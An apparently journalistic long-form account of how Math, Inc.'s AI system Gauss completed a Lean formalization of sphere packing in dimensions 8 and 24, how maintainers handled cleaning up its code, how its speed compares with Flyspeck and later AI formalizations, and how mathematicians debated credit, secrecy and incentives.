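Gauss also reproved special cases of theorems already in Mathlib. For example, Mathlib has a general formula for the Fourier transform of a bell curve, but Gauss proved it again for curves of particular widths. A new version of Lean might break any of these extra proofs.

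The same kind of editing could improve the argument that moves a path away from the point 1. One theorem about any function that is complex-differentiable in the wedge and tends to zero at its tip would be more suitable for a library than separate proofs for a and b. It would cover a, b and their 24-dimensional counterparts, as well as functions unrelated to packings.

### Is this typical of AI-written code?

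Asher and Pellegrino compared Mathlib and two smaller human-written libraries with four AI-generated ones. They also measured Mathlib's own archive of one-off proofs, which people write and review but keep outside the main library:

| Measure | Human-written libraries | AI-generated libraries | Mathlib's one-off proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate claims per theorem | 0.21–0.64 | 0.81–3.22 | 0.89 |
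| Theorems with at least one such claim | 10–21% | 25–49% | 31% |
| Declarations that no other file can use | 1–4% | 14–37% | 3.3% |

The data exclude projects aimed at a single theorem, so they don't cover Gauss's code. The last column is still relevant because people who set out to prove one theorem also pack a lot into each proof. Some of what the maintainers disliked may therefore come from Gauss's goal and not from its being an AI system. The goal doesn't explain the last row, where one-off proofs look like the rest of Mathlib.

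Aryal (2026) measured repetition more directly in *Studying proof data with proof theory*. If a proof contains the same piece several times, you can shorten it by proving that piece once and reusing it. AI-written proofs, mainly OpenAI's, achieved 31 percent of the possible saving, compared with 73 percent for proofs in Mathlib. Part of the gap comes from automated tactics, which produce repetitive proofs whether a person or an AI uses them. Among proofs that use no automation, the figures were 55 percent for AI and 86 percent for Mathlib.

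### What was worth keeping

In *The Story*, the Sphere Packing Project's first blog post about the work, the maintainers call the code extremely impressive for its scale, mathematical sophistication and quality, though "still not quite where we'd like it to be". They describe their own standards as fairly strict, but less so than Mathlib's.

The most obviously reusable result is the finiteness theorem for modular forms that Birkbeck wanted for Mathlib. Loeffler notes that the method he outlines for proving it gives only an upper limit on how many functions are needed to generate the rest. This limit exceeds the exact number by the genus, the number of holes in a surface associated with the symmetries.

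The limit is exact for H₂, H₃ and H₄. They have weight 2, and their shared symmetries form a group with six cosets in the full group, meaning that six shifted copies of it make up the whole. The limit is therefore 2 × 6/12 + 1 = 2. The surface is a sphere, which has no holes, so two functions should be enough, and they are, since H₃ = H₂ + H₄.

Gauss's compression pass had deleted the finiteness theorem as unused, but that is a poor reason to delete a result from a library. Asher and Pellegrino found that Mathlib has the largest share of results not used elsewhere in the library, because it includes them for readers.

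### Why was the clean-up harder than the proof?

Hariharan and colleagues found Gauss's proof harder to shorten than it had been to generate, and they conclude that the next frontier for autoformalization is writing "high-quality reusable code".

One likely reason is that Gauss could use Lean to check whether a proof worked, but not whether a lemma was general enough or a definition was worth having. That depends on what other people will want to prove later. Length can be measured, but the deleted theorem shows what can go wrong when it is the only goal.

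Cleaning up the code also means changing many files at once. To replace `cuspWidth` with Mathlib's version, for example, someone has to find and adapt every proof that uses it. By contrast, Gauss could fill in a missing proof without changing anything else, because the statement to be proved was already fixed.

Hariharan has proposed names for these different jobs and used them as the title of a talk, *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation*, at the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research on 6 August 2026. Verification, roughly, means having a computer confirm that a theorem is true. Formalization in the fuller sense also means expressing the ideas behind the theorem in a formal language, with definitions and steps that people can recognize. Canonization turns the result into general, readable code that becomes part of a shared library.

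Hariharan titled the part of the talk about this project "Canonising a Verification", which fairly describes where Gauss left it. The theorem had a checked proof, and the team had already formalized many of the ideas, but most of the new code was not ready for others to build on.

Mathematicians who only want to check their own results don't need the last step. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, is written for them, and treats building a reusable library as a separate task with its own advice. If the project had aimed only to certify that E8 is the densest packing, it could have stopped in February.

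Unreviewed code causes problems when others build on it. Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, calls this problem "semantic debt". In Guu's project, joining two large formal developments repeatedly raised doubts about whether the formal statements meant what people expected. Gauss's `cuspWidth` could cause a mild case of this, because someone who recognizes the name from a textbook might assume it is as general as Mathlib's version. The packing theorem doesn't depend on that assumption, but a later project might.

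### Splitting up the pull request

At a special packathon on 24 February, the team agreed on a plan, which Hariharan summarized on the forum. They marked the large pull request as a draft so that nobody would merge it by accident. Math, Inc. would divide it into three smaller draft pull requests, on modular forms, the magic function and the inequalities, each matching one maintainer's area. The team would not merge these either.

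Volunteers would pick theorems from one of the drafts, edit them, and submit them as new pull requests, naming Gauss as a co-author unless they had completely replaced its proof. Each request should cover one idea, include an API for any new definition, and stay under 1,000 lines, preferably a few hundred. After each merge, the company would update its draft to match. Gauss's shortened proof had added about 40,000 lines to the project, so merging it all would have taken at least 40 requests, or more than 130 at 300 lines each. That was a lot of work for volunteers, and some mathematicians feared that nobody would finish it.

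The team also planned for Hariharan to go back to the earlier pull requests by human contributors, which Gauss had overtaken. Wherever one was better than Gauss's version, the team would merge it instead.

Two days later, Poiroux reported that even the first division was difficult:

- The three areas depended on each other through definitions and lemmas that Gauss had introduced.
- Gauss's files used Lean's module system, and such files cannot import files that don't.
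- Gauss's code used Lean 4.28.0, while the main branch was still on 4.27.0.

He saw two ways around the first problem. The drafts could build on each other in sequence, but then nobody could merge any code about the inequalities until the team had accepted the code about modular forms. Alternatively, each draft could contain placeholders for what it needed from the others.

Snir Broshi, who was following the discussion, suggested using `sorry` for the placeholders. This works for theorems but doesn't work well for definitions, because if you define a number as `sorry`, nobody can prove what the number is.

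Birkbeck favoured converting the main branch to the module system first, then making as many small pull requests as possible. Some would have to wait for others, but reviewers could work through them in order.

### Where the code is now

The main branch moved to Lean 4.28.0 on 4 March, according to Reservoir, an index of Lean packages. That removed one of Poiroux's obstacles.

In April, Hariharan and colleagues released their paper as *A Milestone in Formalization* (2026), and later retitled it *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*. The abstract still calls the February result a significant milestone, but the new title better suits the paper, whose last section is about unfinished work.

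The conference version, online by July, gives the clearest account of the clean-up. It calls Gauss's large pull request an "archived artifact", so the team had kept to its decision not to merge it. According to the paper, another pull request will prove the two inequalities using Lee's argument. That request is number 331 and Gauss's is 341. GitHub numbers requests in order, so someone had opened the other one before Gauss's proof became public. So, at least for the inequalities, the team planned to use its own approach in the main project even though Gauss had already supplied a complete proof.

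People have kept the repository up to date since then. Reservoir lists these versions, among others, with the size of the compiled code:

| Date | Lean version | Compiled size |
|---|---|---|
| 17 August 2025 | 4.22.0 | 14.0 MB |
| 27 January 2026 | 4.27.0 | 24.0 MB |
| 10 June 2026 | 4.30.0 | 20.6 MB |
| 15 July 2026 | 4.31.0 | 20.3 MB |
| 5 November 2026 | 4.35.0 | 19.4 MB |
| 25 November 2026 | 4.37.0-rc1 | 19.0 MB |

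The January version is from three days before the team learned of Gauss's proof, so it contains none of the code from the final run. The compiled files have since shrunk by a fifth, whereas merging all of Gauss's code would have made the source about three times as long and probably enlarged the compiled files too. This suggests that the team has not simply merged the archive, but the evidence is indirect, because a new version of Lean can store the same code more compactly, and moving material to Mathlib also makes a project smaller.

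It is unconfirmed whether the main branch is free of `sorry`. On 26 February its main theorem still had a `sorry` in place of a proof, and the conference paper shows that the inequalities were still being added. The compiled size doesn't show whether the proof is complete, since a complete proof could be much shorter than Gauss's.

The archived code will get harder to use as Lean changes. Lean is now nine versions past 4.28, and unless someone keeps updating the code, anyone who wants a theorem from it may have to repair the proof first.

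Mathlib now contains E₂, which came from the human side of the project. There is no confirmation that it includes any of Gauss's code, including the theorem that Birkbeck wanted. The maintainers promised a second blog post, on the technical details, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December. The full paper does not seem to have appeared by then either, and the conference version still describes it as forthcoming.

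### Can AI do the cleaning too?

AI systems have already done some of it. Gauss did the compression pass, Birkbeck used Codex to find the new definitions, and Poiroux offered to convert the main branch to the module system automatically. These tasks have clear instructions and are easy to check, because the code must still compile and still contain the theorem.

Hariharan ended his August talk with a section called "Towards Autocanonisation", meaning that AI systems would do the remaining work too. Some of the tools for this exist. Asher and Pellegrino describe Proof-Refactor, which extracts lemmas from long proofs, and ProofOptimizer, which shortens AI-generated proofs. Other tools use a language model to flag duplicated material and unnecessary hypotheses.

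A system that cleans up code by itself also needs a way to tell whether it has improved the code. Asher and Pellegrino's measurements might help, since they take little computation and don't rely on a model's judgment. But Asher and Pellegrino have not tested whether the measurements improve when people refactor a library, and they leave open whether the measurements match what maintainers mean by quality.

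## How does the speed compare with earlier formalizations?

In its sphere-packing announcement, Math, Inc. compares Gauss's three weeks of work with the largest human formalizations, which "can define careers and take a decade or longer". One of those was also about sphere packing: Hales and his collaborators spent eleven and a half years formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture. Gauss was fast, but the two jobs were too different for the ratio of their times to mean much. A better comparison is with the human team's forecast that dimension 8 needed another six months. Gauss finished it in five days, so by that measure it was about 36 times as fast over the last stretch of the proof.

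### Eleven years on the Kepler conjecture

Hales and his former student Samuel Ferguson announced their proof of the Kepler conjecture in August 1998. It had about 300 pages of text and a large amount of computer code. The *Annals of Mathematics* sent it to twelve referees, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth, whose father László had suggested the strategy in 1953. In 2003 the referees reported that they were "99% certain" the proof was sound but couldn't verify all the computer calculations, according to experimentalmath.info's *Formal proof completed for Kepler's conjecture on sphere packing*. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024), Hales recalls that the referees eventually became exhausted and quit. The full proof did not appear in print until 2006.

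Without waiting for that, Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to formalize the proof, in January 2003 and estimated that it would take 20 years. The team finished on 10 August 2014. Hales estimates that the project took about 20 work-years and produced about half a million lines of code. Its completion announcement credits 39 people, including students, editors and outside advisers. Avigad was one of the advisers, and Jason Rute, who later questioned Gauss's developers on the Lean forum, helped formalize the text.

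*A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* by Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015; journal publication 2017) is the official account. Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow checked one large calculation in the proof assistant Isabelle, and the rest of the team worked in another, HOL Light, whose kernel is only a few hundred lines long. No tool could transfer the Isabelle result to HOL Light, so someone translated its statement by hand. The team thought an error was most likely to occur in that translation.

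### What made it take so long?

The proof reduces the problem from an arbitrary packing of balls of radius 1 to a single ball and its neighbours. Each neighbour has a weight of (2.52 − t)/0.52, where t is the distance between the centres. A ball that touches the central one has t = 2 and weight 1, and the weight falls to 0 at t = 2.52. Much of the proof shows that the weights of all the neighbours within that distance never add up to more than 12. The grocer's stack of oranges reaches exactly 12, because each orange touches twelve others and the next nearest are too far away to count.

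An arrangement that broke this limit would correspond to a graph, a network of points and lines, with certain special properties. A computer lists all the graphs with those properties, of which there were 18,762 in the final version, and then rules them out. To do this, it writes down inequalities that the distances and angles would have to satisfy and shows that they have no solution. Hales and colleagues give a small example:

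x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15, x + y ≤ 6, x ≥ 5.

Multiplying the second inequality by 1.42 and adding it to the first cancels the terms in y and leaves 2.42x ≤ 11.67. So x is less than 4.83, which contradicts x ≥ 5. Finding the multiplier 1.42 may take some searching, but the search program doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the proof assistant only needs to check the arithmetic. Flyspeck had 43,078 problems of this type, most of them much larger, and HOL Light could check them all in about 15 hours.

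The nonlinear inequalities were much harder. There were nearly a thousand, with up to six variables each. The team proved them with interval arithmetic, as Viazovska did for her two inequalities, but the intervals easily become too wide to be useful. For example, to show that x − arctan x is positive for x between 1 and 2, you could subtract the full range of arctan x from the full range of x. That only shows the answer is between −0.11 and 1.22, so it could still be negative. A calculation that also uses derivatives narrows the range to between 0.108 and 0.927.

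If the result is still too wide, you can cut the region into smaller pieces and try each one. This takes little computation for one variable, but cutting the range of each of six variables into ten parts gives a million boxes.

HOL Light also performs every addition and multiplication as a series of logical inferences, which is far slower than ordinary computer arithmetic. Alexey Solovyev sped this up, partly by building large lookup tables for addition and multiplication inside HOL Light. The inequalities still took about 5,000 processor-hours, or just under a week on the 32 processors that the team ran in parallel.

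Meanwhile, Hales was changing the proof. His revised text had grown to nearly 600 pages when Christian Marchal found a better way of dividing up space in 2007, and Hales rebuilt the argument around it. Each week he considered whether it would help more to improve the proof or to formalize the version he had, and until shortly before the end he always decided to improve it. The team also corrected hundreds of small errors and a more serious one.

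So a good part of the eleven years was spent on mathematics. Viazovska's proof needed much less mathematical work, because experts had accepted it long before anyone began to formalize it, and Lee had already found a simpler proof of its two inequalities.

### Three weeks on the prime number theorem

Gauss's first large job makes a closer comparison, because people were formalizing a similar theorem in Lean at about the same time. The prime number theorem says that the number of primes up to x is close to x/log x when x is large. The strong version uses a more accurate estimate, the integral of 1/log t from 2 to x, and says how far off it can be. The error is at most a constant times

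x e^(−c√(log x)),

for some positive number c.

The human project, which Alex Kontorovich and Tao organized, took about 18 months to reach a version with a weaker bound on the error. In September 2025 Math, Inc. announced that Gauss had proved the strong version in about three weeks. The company's project page describes about 25,000 lines of Lean with some 1,100 theorems and definitions.

A dense, human-written blueprint helped Gauss a lot. In *The Shape of Math To Come*, Kontorovich (2025) credits Lichtman with breaking the proof into steps, which Gauss then translated and proved. In Poiroux's forum thread about the project, Adam Topaz said most of these steps were so small that an ordinary proof would leave them implicit. Poiroux said the steps got larger as Gauss improved.

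Gauss wrote four of the main files from scratch and adapted three others, including the one named after the strong theorem, from Kontorovich and Tao's human project. Poiroux said that adapting them involved changing a few statements and having Gauss repair the proofs.

Rute thought it was misleading to compare the three weeks with the 18 months, because the volunteers had been learning Lean as they went. He pointed out that Avigad, John Harrison and Mario Carneiro had each formalized the prime number theorem before, probably in less time, and could do it much faster today.

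### The projects side by side

| | Flyspeck | Strong prime number theorem | Sphere packing, dimension 8 | Sphere packing, dimension 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 11½ years | About 3 weeks | 5 days | 2 weeks |
| People | 39 credited, about 20 work-years | Lichtman and others at Math, Inc.; hours unknown | A few at Math, Inc.; hours unknown | Unknown |
| Lines of code | About 500,000 | About 25,000 | From 20,000 to 80,000, then cut to 60,000 | About 120,000 |
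| Starting material | A new proof that referees could not fully check | A dense blueprint and the human project's code | The human team's blueprint and code | The 2016 paper and the finished code for dimension 8 |
| Human guidance | People wrote the proof scripts | People revised the blueprint and checked key statements | Three technical requests but no mathematical hints, according to Poiroux | Nothing but the paper, according to Poiroux |
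| Proof assistant | HOL Light and Isabelle | Lean | Lean | Lean |

The three Gauss columns show progress. In September 2025, a mathematician had to break a proof into tiny steps for Gauss. Five months later, Gauss apparently needed no such help with a longer and more varied proof. The comparison with Flyspeck is much less informative.

### Calendar time is not labour

Twenty work-years spread over eleven and a half years averages fewer than two people working full time. A project can therefore last a decade because few people have time for it.

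The prime number theorem project shows even more clearly that calendar time is a poor measure of work. Kontorovich told the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that software engineers had been volunteering a few hours at weekends. During the second week of a workshop, the participants worked on the remaining goals for eight hours a day, and after five days Kontorovich could add the last step. Nobody has published a similar record of hours for the human sphere-packing team, whose members were mostly studying or teaching at the time.

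Gauss's five days are just as hard to convert into labour, because the company has not disclosed how many agents it ran or how much the computing cost.

The projects also had different starting points. When Gauss produced its first complete proof in dimension 8, people had already written a quarter of the lines. Gauss could also use Mathlib from the first day, while the Flyspeck team had a smaller library, and HOL Light's collection of results about geometry and integration grew largely to meet that project's needs.

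The two Lean projects built libraries as well as proving a theorem, which helps explain why they were slow. Flyspeck did less of this. Hales writes that apart from Harrison's libraries, the team mostly proved its lemmas only in the form it needed. For example, it used a special case of the Jordan curve theorem instead of the general one. Flyspeck was slow mainly because the proof was long and unsettled and required heavy computation.

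### More lines do not mean more work

Line count isn't a good guide to how much a formalization has achieved, because it can fall sharply while the mathematical result stays the same. In its announcement, Math, Inc. ranks its own projects by length: 3,500 lines in June 2025, 25,000 that September and about 200,000 in February 2026. It adds that the largest human projects rarely exceed 500,000 lines. Gauss's sphere-packing code reached 500,000 lines at its peak, about as long as Flyspeck. The company then used Gauss to remove 60 percent of it without losing either theorem.

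In a smaller example, Kontorovich wrote, with Claude's help, a Lean proof that the square root of 2 is irrational. The proof was about 140 lines long, but Mathlib already had the theorem, so a single citation would have been enough.

AI-written proofs often contain material that lengthens them without benefit. Aryal found that 40 percent of the proofs in a collection from OpenAI would be smaller without their intermediate claims, compared with 13 percent of the proofs in Mathlib. The study measured the proof terms that Lean's kernel checks, so layout and comments did not affect the result.

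Kontorovich proposes measuring time instead. His "formalization factor" is the time needed to discover and formalize a result, divided by the time needed to discover it and write it up in the usual way. He guessed in September 2025 that the factor was still perhaps 10 or 100, and he expects most mathematicians to switch to formal proofs once it drops below 1. We can't calculate the factor for sphere packing from Gauss's runs, because Viazovska and her co-authors had found the proofs ten years earlier without Lean.

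### Six more months

According to Math, Inc., the human team estimated that dimension 8 alone would have taken "six more months of work with existing tools". This is the fairest comparison available because the theorem, the proof assistant, and the starting blueprint and code are all the same. The estimate leaves out the two years the team had already spent, which Gauss benefited from.

It is still only a forecast, and I wouldn't rely on it too heavily. Only the company reports it, and it does not appear in the paper that Hariharan and colleagues wrote with Poiroux. Experts can also badly misjudge how long a formalization will take. Hales expected Flyspeck to take 20 years, and it took little more than half that.

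"Existing tools" is also ambiguous, because by January 2026 the team was already using Claude and had received code from Aristotle and an earlier version of Gauss. If the estimate included such help, the comparison is between the new Gauss and people using slightly older AI systems, rather than people working without AI. The six months would also have been calendar time for a team with other commitments, so a few people working on nothing else might have finished sooner.

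The team hoped to finish in six months with a proof in readable code that other projects could use. Gauss delivered a proof in five days, but the code needed so much editing that the team decided not to merge it. The factor of 36 therefore applies only to producing a complete proof that the kernel accepts.

No comparable estimate exists for dimension 24, where no human project had started.

### What later projects cost

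In the September 2025 forum discussion, Rute doubted that Gauss's approach would scale to Fermat's Last Theorem, joking that Lichtman would first have to learn the proof. A year later, Claude formalized a proof of the theorem in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes dozens of agents writing 13 million lines of Lean, with a person only occasionally telling them what to do next. Several earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. Such feats had become so common by then that the formalization "hardly caused a stir", as Computational Complexity put it a week later.

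Anthropic reports that formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem used about six billion output tokens, the small chunks of text that a language model produces. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) gives the price of one Claude model as $25 per million output tokens. At that rate, the output would cost about $150,000, not counting the text that the agents read. This is a rough estimate because Anthropic used an internal model that has no public price.

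Formalization can be fast without a big budget. Anthropic researchers also formalized Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, in three days using three personal subscriptions. By contrast, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues spent $100,000 and one week formalizing a graduate textbook (*Automatic Textbook Formalization*, 2026). They judged that a team of human experts would have cost at least as much.

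The fullest accounts come from a project on the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about three-dimensional shapes that Grigori Perelman proved in 2002 and 2003. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (Zhang, Delaval and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main phase took a little over two weeks that September. The team spent about $20,000 on AI subscriptions and $5,000 on renting servers. The finished code had 3.2 million lines, 2.8 million of which were needed for the final theorem. About 650,000 lines were used to formalize a classical result that the team's source mentions in a footnote.

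The two weeks came after months of preparation. Three engineers and a group of mathematicians had started in May. They produced about 500,000 lines of Lean, were unhappy with the quality, and started again in September with 90 carefully chosen intermediate statements. Mathematicians reviewed these statements and stepped in when the agents were stuck. In one case, the agents kept trying to use a theorem about complete spaces on a problem where it did not apply, until a mathematician identified the missing local argument.

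Counting only the main phase, Zhang and colleagues took about as long to formalize the Poincaré conjecture as Gauss took for dimension 24. Counting from the first preparations, dimension 8 took almost two years and the Poincaré conjecture more than four months. The $25,000 spent on computing also leaves out wages, which for three engineers over that period probably came to more. The Isabelle experiment had the same problem on a much smaller scale. The AI's work on two proofs cost $139 and $140, but the researchers found the human work harder to quantify.

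## Why did mathematicians disagree about whether this was good news?

Mathematicians disagreed about how Math, Inc. had behaved, who deserved the credit, and whether a finished proof would help or hinder the slower work that the human team cared about. Hardly anyone doubted that Gauss's proof was correct, and the people it upset were not opposed to AI. By January 2026 the team had worked with several AI systems and had publicly invited companies to join in.

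### Did Math, Inc. work in secret?

The maintainers of the Sphere Packing Project write that "shocked" would be "a colossal understatement" of their reaction. Hariharan told Scientific American that he and his colleagues had put two years of work into the project, "and then Math, Inc., solves it". The team had planned to base a student's undergraduate thesis on part of the formalization. Hariharan's own master's project had been safe while the repository was private, but a later student didn't have that protection.

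Avigad calls the company's act a "drive-by proving", a phrase he credits to Matthew Ballard, a mathematician active in the Lean community. Ballard expected AI to speed up formalization. In September 2025, in Poiroux's forum thread about the prime number theorem, he sketched a process in which experts would split up a problem and choose the definitions, and AI would fill in what it could. The experts would then use the result to improve the definitions, and the AI would try again. In a drive-by proving, the experts see only the last round, and by then changing a definition means repairing a finished proof.

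The silence also made it harder to avoid duplicate work. The team had divided the proof into small tasks that volunteers could reserve, so that two people would not prove the same lemma. This system works only if everyone says what they are working on. In late January, volunteers were still meeting to discuss lemmas that Gauss had already proved or was about to prove.

Poiroux gave the company's side to Scientific American. Besides pointing to its small staff and its surprise at the result, he admitted that "in the excitement, we didn't fully consider the consequences". He understood why outsiders might think the company had hidden its progress on purpose, and he promised more care in future. (The article is a translation from German, so the quotations may not be word for word.)

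A shortage of people explains why Math, Inc. stopped sending pull requests, but not why it stopped writing to the team, since a short email would have been enough. Surprise is a better excuse, because the company couldn't have given notice of something it didn't expect. But the company said in its announcement that it had set out to finish the project, and Avigad believes it wanted to show off its new system and chose to work in secret. The public evidence doesn't settle what the company intended.

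Math, Inc. told the team before it told the public. Hariharan heard the news 24 days before the joint announcement, and the company waited while the maintainers reviewed the code. David Bessis leaves this out in *The fall of the theorem economy* when he writes that the company went silent until its announcement.

The harshest critic has been Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University. In July the US National Academies held a meeting on AI and mathematical knowledge, with Jesse Han, the head of Math, Inc., on the programme. On his blog, siliconreckoner (2026), Harris compared this to the Federal Reserve inviting a famous bank robber to discuss the future of banking. He also worries more generally that technology companies will bring trade secrets and non-disclosure agreements into mathematics, which has done without them. Math, Inc. has not released the history of Gauss's run,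 which is a small example of such secrecy.

### Who deserves the credit?

Gauss relied on almost two years of planning and coding, mostly by people early in their careers. Avigad reports that the team feared the company would advertise the result as a success for AI alone. Several prominent members of the Lean community helped the project's leaders respond, and the company agreed to announcements that credited the team.

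Math, Inc. uses the modest wording that was agreed, writing that it has "helped formally verify" the two theorems. It also calls the work the only formalization of a Fields Medal-winning result from this century, and firsts of that kind attract attention and investment.

A company and a team can agree on a press release, but they can't control how others describe the event. EPFL, Viazovska's university, gives Gauss a "decisive role" but says that it helped to complete "certain intermediate steps". That undersells Gauss, which supplied every proof that was still missing. On the other side, Live Science's opinion piece *AI just verified a proof that earned one of math's most prestigious prizes* mentions only AI in its headline, although the text mentions a collaboration between humans and AI.

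The paper by Hariharan and colleagues is more exact. It says that people wrote all the code in its main mathematical section before Gauss's final run, and it describes Gauss's work separately. Hariharan is listed first, and the other authors, who include Poiroux but not Gauss, follow in alphabetical order.

This fits a norm that mathematicians and other scholars proposed that summer. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026) argues that credit and responsibility belong to people, not to automated systems. The team's clean-up rules ask volunteers to name Gauss as a co-author of any pull request that keeps part of its proof, but this label mainly shows reviewers where the code came from, and the declaration asks for such disclosure too.

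Credit matters most to people who don't yet have a permanent job. If a company finishes a project first, a student may lose a thesis topic or the chance to tell employers that they finished the proof, while Viazovska still has her Fields Medal and professorship. The company did more to address this complaint than any other. On 3 March, eight days after the announcement, Avigad wrote that the community was "cautiously optimistic" about the collaboration.

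### Was it worth formalizing a theorem that nobody doubted?

Avigad called the formalization "close to worthless" on its own, without the understanding and reusable library that the team wanted from it. In the same essay, he treated Gauss's success as important evidence about AI.

Avigad pairs Gauss's proof with an experiment from the same month. On 5 February, eleven mathematicians posted ten problems from their own research. They had solved each one with a proof of about five pages but had not yet published the proofs. Two commercial AI systems did poorly in the group's own tests. The group then invited AI developers to try, and Google DeepMind's system Aletheia solved six of the ten. From the two events Avigad concludes that "AI will soon be able to prove theorems better than we can". So he thinks Gauss's proof taught mathematicians a lot about AI, even though it added almost nothing to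 what they know about spheres.

A theorem everyone accepts is a good choice for testing a system like Gauss. If Gauss had failed on a doubtful theorem, nobody could have told whether the theorem or the system was at fault. Researchers have long tested new methods on settled problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), François Charton, who began applying machine learning to mathematics in 2019, started with problems whose solutions he already knew.

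The company that gives a demonstration benefits most from it, though. The Leiden Declaration objects to companies using particular mathematical tasks to advertise how well their products reason in general. Bessis has a similar complaint. He thinks investors hear that AI mastered chess and Go and conclude that it can "solve" mathematics in the same way. He rejects the comparison because a chess game ends with a winner, while the point of a theorem is what people come to understand by proving it.

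Gauss sped up the work, but Hales and his colleagues had already reached the same level of certainty for the Kepler conjecture without it. Live Science is therefore wrong to claim that even a large team of specialists could not have reached this level unaided.

Gauss also produced some new formal mathematics, including the finiteness theorem for modular forms that Birkbeck wanted for Mathlib and the argument for moving a path away from the point 1. Bessis doubts that such code is worth much as it stands. People learn whether ordinary software is useful by running it, and they report the bugs. A Lean library has no users of that kind, only people who may need one of its theorems years later. They have to be able to find, understand and apply the theorem, so a correct proof that nobody can read gives them little to build on.

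He goes too far when he asks who would merge a "200,000-line unaudited vibe-coded blob". The maintainers had reviewed the 8-dimensional code before the announcement. Parts of the code can be merged without the rest, and a theorem with a clear statement is useful even if its proof is ugly.

### Who will make the proof usable?

Bessis, who left mathematical research to found a machine-learning company, begins his essay with a theorem he never wrote up. He found the proof shortly before his last invited talk and announced the result at the bottom of the final slide. He hoped a younger mathematician would work out the details, but he now thinks he "killed the incentive for anyone to write it up" because he had already taken the credit.

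He believes that Math, Inc. has done the same to sphere packing. His argument has four steps:

1. Mathematicians reward people for proving theorems, and give much less credit for good definitions or clear explanations.
2. This worked well enough in the past because a hard theorem usually required new ideas, so a proof showed that its author had found some.
3. AI systems can now produce proofs without producing ideas that other people can use.
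4. A company can therefore take the reward for being first, and anyone who tidies up afterwards gets almost nothing.

He expects formal mathematics to split into two layers. One is Mathlib, which people can read. The other is "Mathslop", his name for theorems that everyone knows to be true because of proofs nobody has ever understood.

Patrick Massot, a topologist and an expert on formalization, predicted more bluntly that AI companies, "especially Math Inc", would turn the area into a "giant radioactive wasteland that will never be able to sustain life again". He also predicted that mathematicians would never get the understanding they had hoped for. He advised young people to work on less glamorous projects, which companies are less likely to destroy.

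In *AI and formalization*, Baez (2026) quotes Massot's warning and suggests that famous and powerful mathematicians should keep saying that understanding is what matters, and should reward the people who pursue it. Baez accepts the first step of Bessis's argument but treats it as a habit that mathematicians can change. If hiring committees gave real credit for turning a machine's proof into a good library, finishing first would matter much less.

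Work on the human project's repository has continued since February, which doesn't support the bleakest predictions. Team members had wanted to learn the mathematics and build a library, and neither goal depended on being first. They can still earn ordinary academic credit from the paper they have published and the fuller one they plan.

But this project had unusual advantages. The theorem was famous, a Fields medallist was involved, and a team had committed to the project long before Gauss finished the proof. The 24-dimensional code has no such team, and the maintainers' February plan covered only dimension 8. If Bessis is right about incentives, the 24-dimensional code should show signs of neglect first.

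His own career has evidence on both sides. Nobody wrote up the theorem on the slide. He also abandoned a paper on what he calls Garside categories, because he couldn't face writing hundreds of pages of routine preliminaries, but other mathematicians took up his definitions, and a 700-page book later supplied much of what was missing. One difference is that the paper gave people concepts they could use in their own work, while the slide gave only a result. That suggests the useful parts of Gauss's code have a better chance than the rest.

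### Should teams still work in public?

Gauss could finish the 8-dimensional proof so quickly because the team had published its definitions, code and blueprint for volunteers to use. A team that wants to finish its own project now has a reason to keep such materials private.

Tao warned in September that this was becoming a general problem, in a post quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). He wrote that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a huge AI effort to "flatten" it before the original project reaches its full potential. He feared that mathematicians would stop sharing promising ideas, which would reverse centuries of open science.

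The philosopher Fenner Tanswell, whom Harris quotes, describes a worst case in which rival companies' AI agents finish every open project so quickly that people can no longer contribute to joint projects at all. Secrecy would be a poor defence for a formalization project, because it would make it harder for a company's AI to finish the project first but leave far fewer people to do the work. The sphere-packing team attracted volunteers by opening its repository.

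Massot's advice to choose less glamorous topics may also give less protection than he hoped. In 2026 Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues used AI to formalize an entire graduate textbook, an unlikely choice for attracting publicity.

### Who welcomed it?

Months before the sphere-packing announcement, Jason Rute asked Buzzard on the Lean forum whether he would be happy or sad if Math, Inc. beat his own Lean project to a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. "I would be elated!" Buzzard replied. Two minutes later he added that he was very unsure how well such systems would handle definitions, especially in Mathlib's style.

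The second remark fit sphere packing, where Gauss did well with people's definitions but wrote mostly rudimentary ones of its own. The first stopped being hypothetical a year later, when Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard remained enthusiastic about AI in the meantime. Harris quotes a blog post in which Buzzard recalled telling a colleague at Imperial College that any doctoral student not paying $200 a month for the best models was crazy.

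Rute had asked Buzzard the question because Gauss had just "scooped" the human project on the prime number theorem, which many volunteers had joined to learn Lean. Rute pointed out that they could move to another project, but a company might scoop that one too. He still thought that a quick AI proof and a slow, careful human proof each had its own strengths.

Much of the disagreement comes from people wanting different things from a project. Someone who wants a particular theorem in Lean gains from any correct proof, whoever writes it. Someone who wants to learn can still formalize the theorem again, just as students re-prove old theorems. But a thesis usually has to contain something new, so a student in the middle of one had more to lose than Buzzard, who was elated.

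Kontorovich, who organized the prime number theorem project with Tao, was also positive. He called Gauss's proof "a great achievement" that showed how close mathematicians were to formalizing much more, much faster, though he added that there were many caveats. Math, Inc. had told him and Tao about the proof some weeks before announcing it publicly. In a later passage that Bessis quotes, Kontorovich says that a one-off formalization still has to be turned into library mathematics, which is "extremely difficult and time-consuming" and can change the definitions and sometimes even the theorem's statement.

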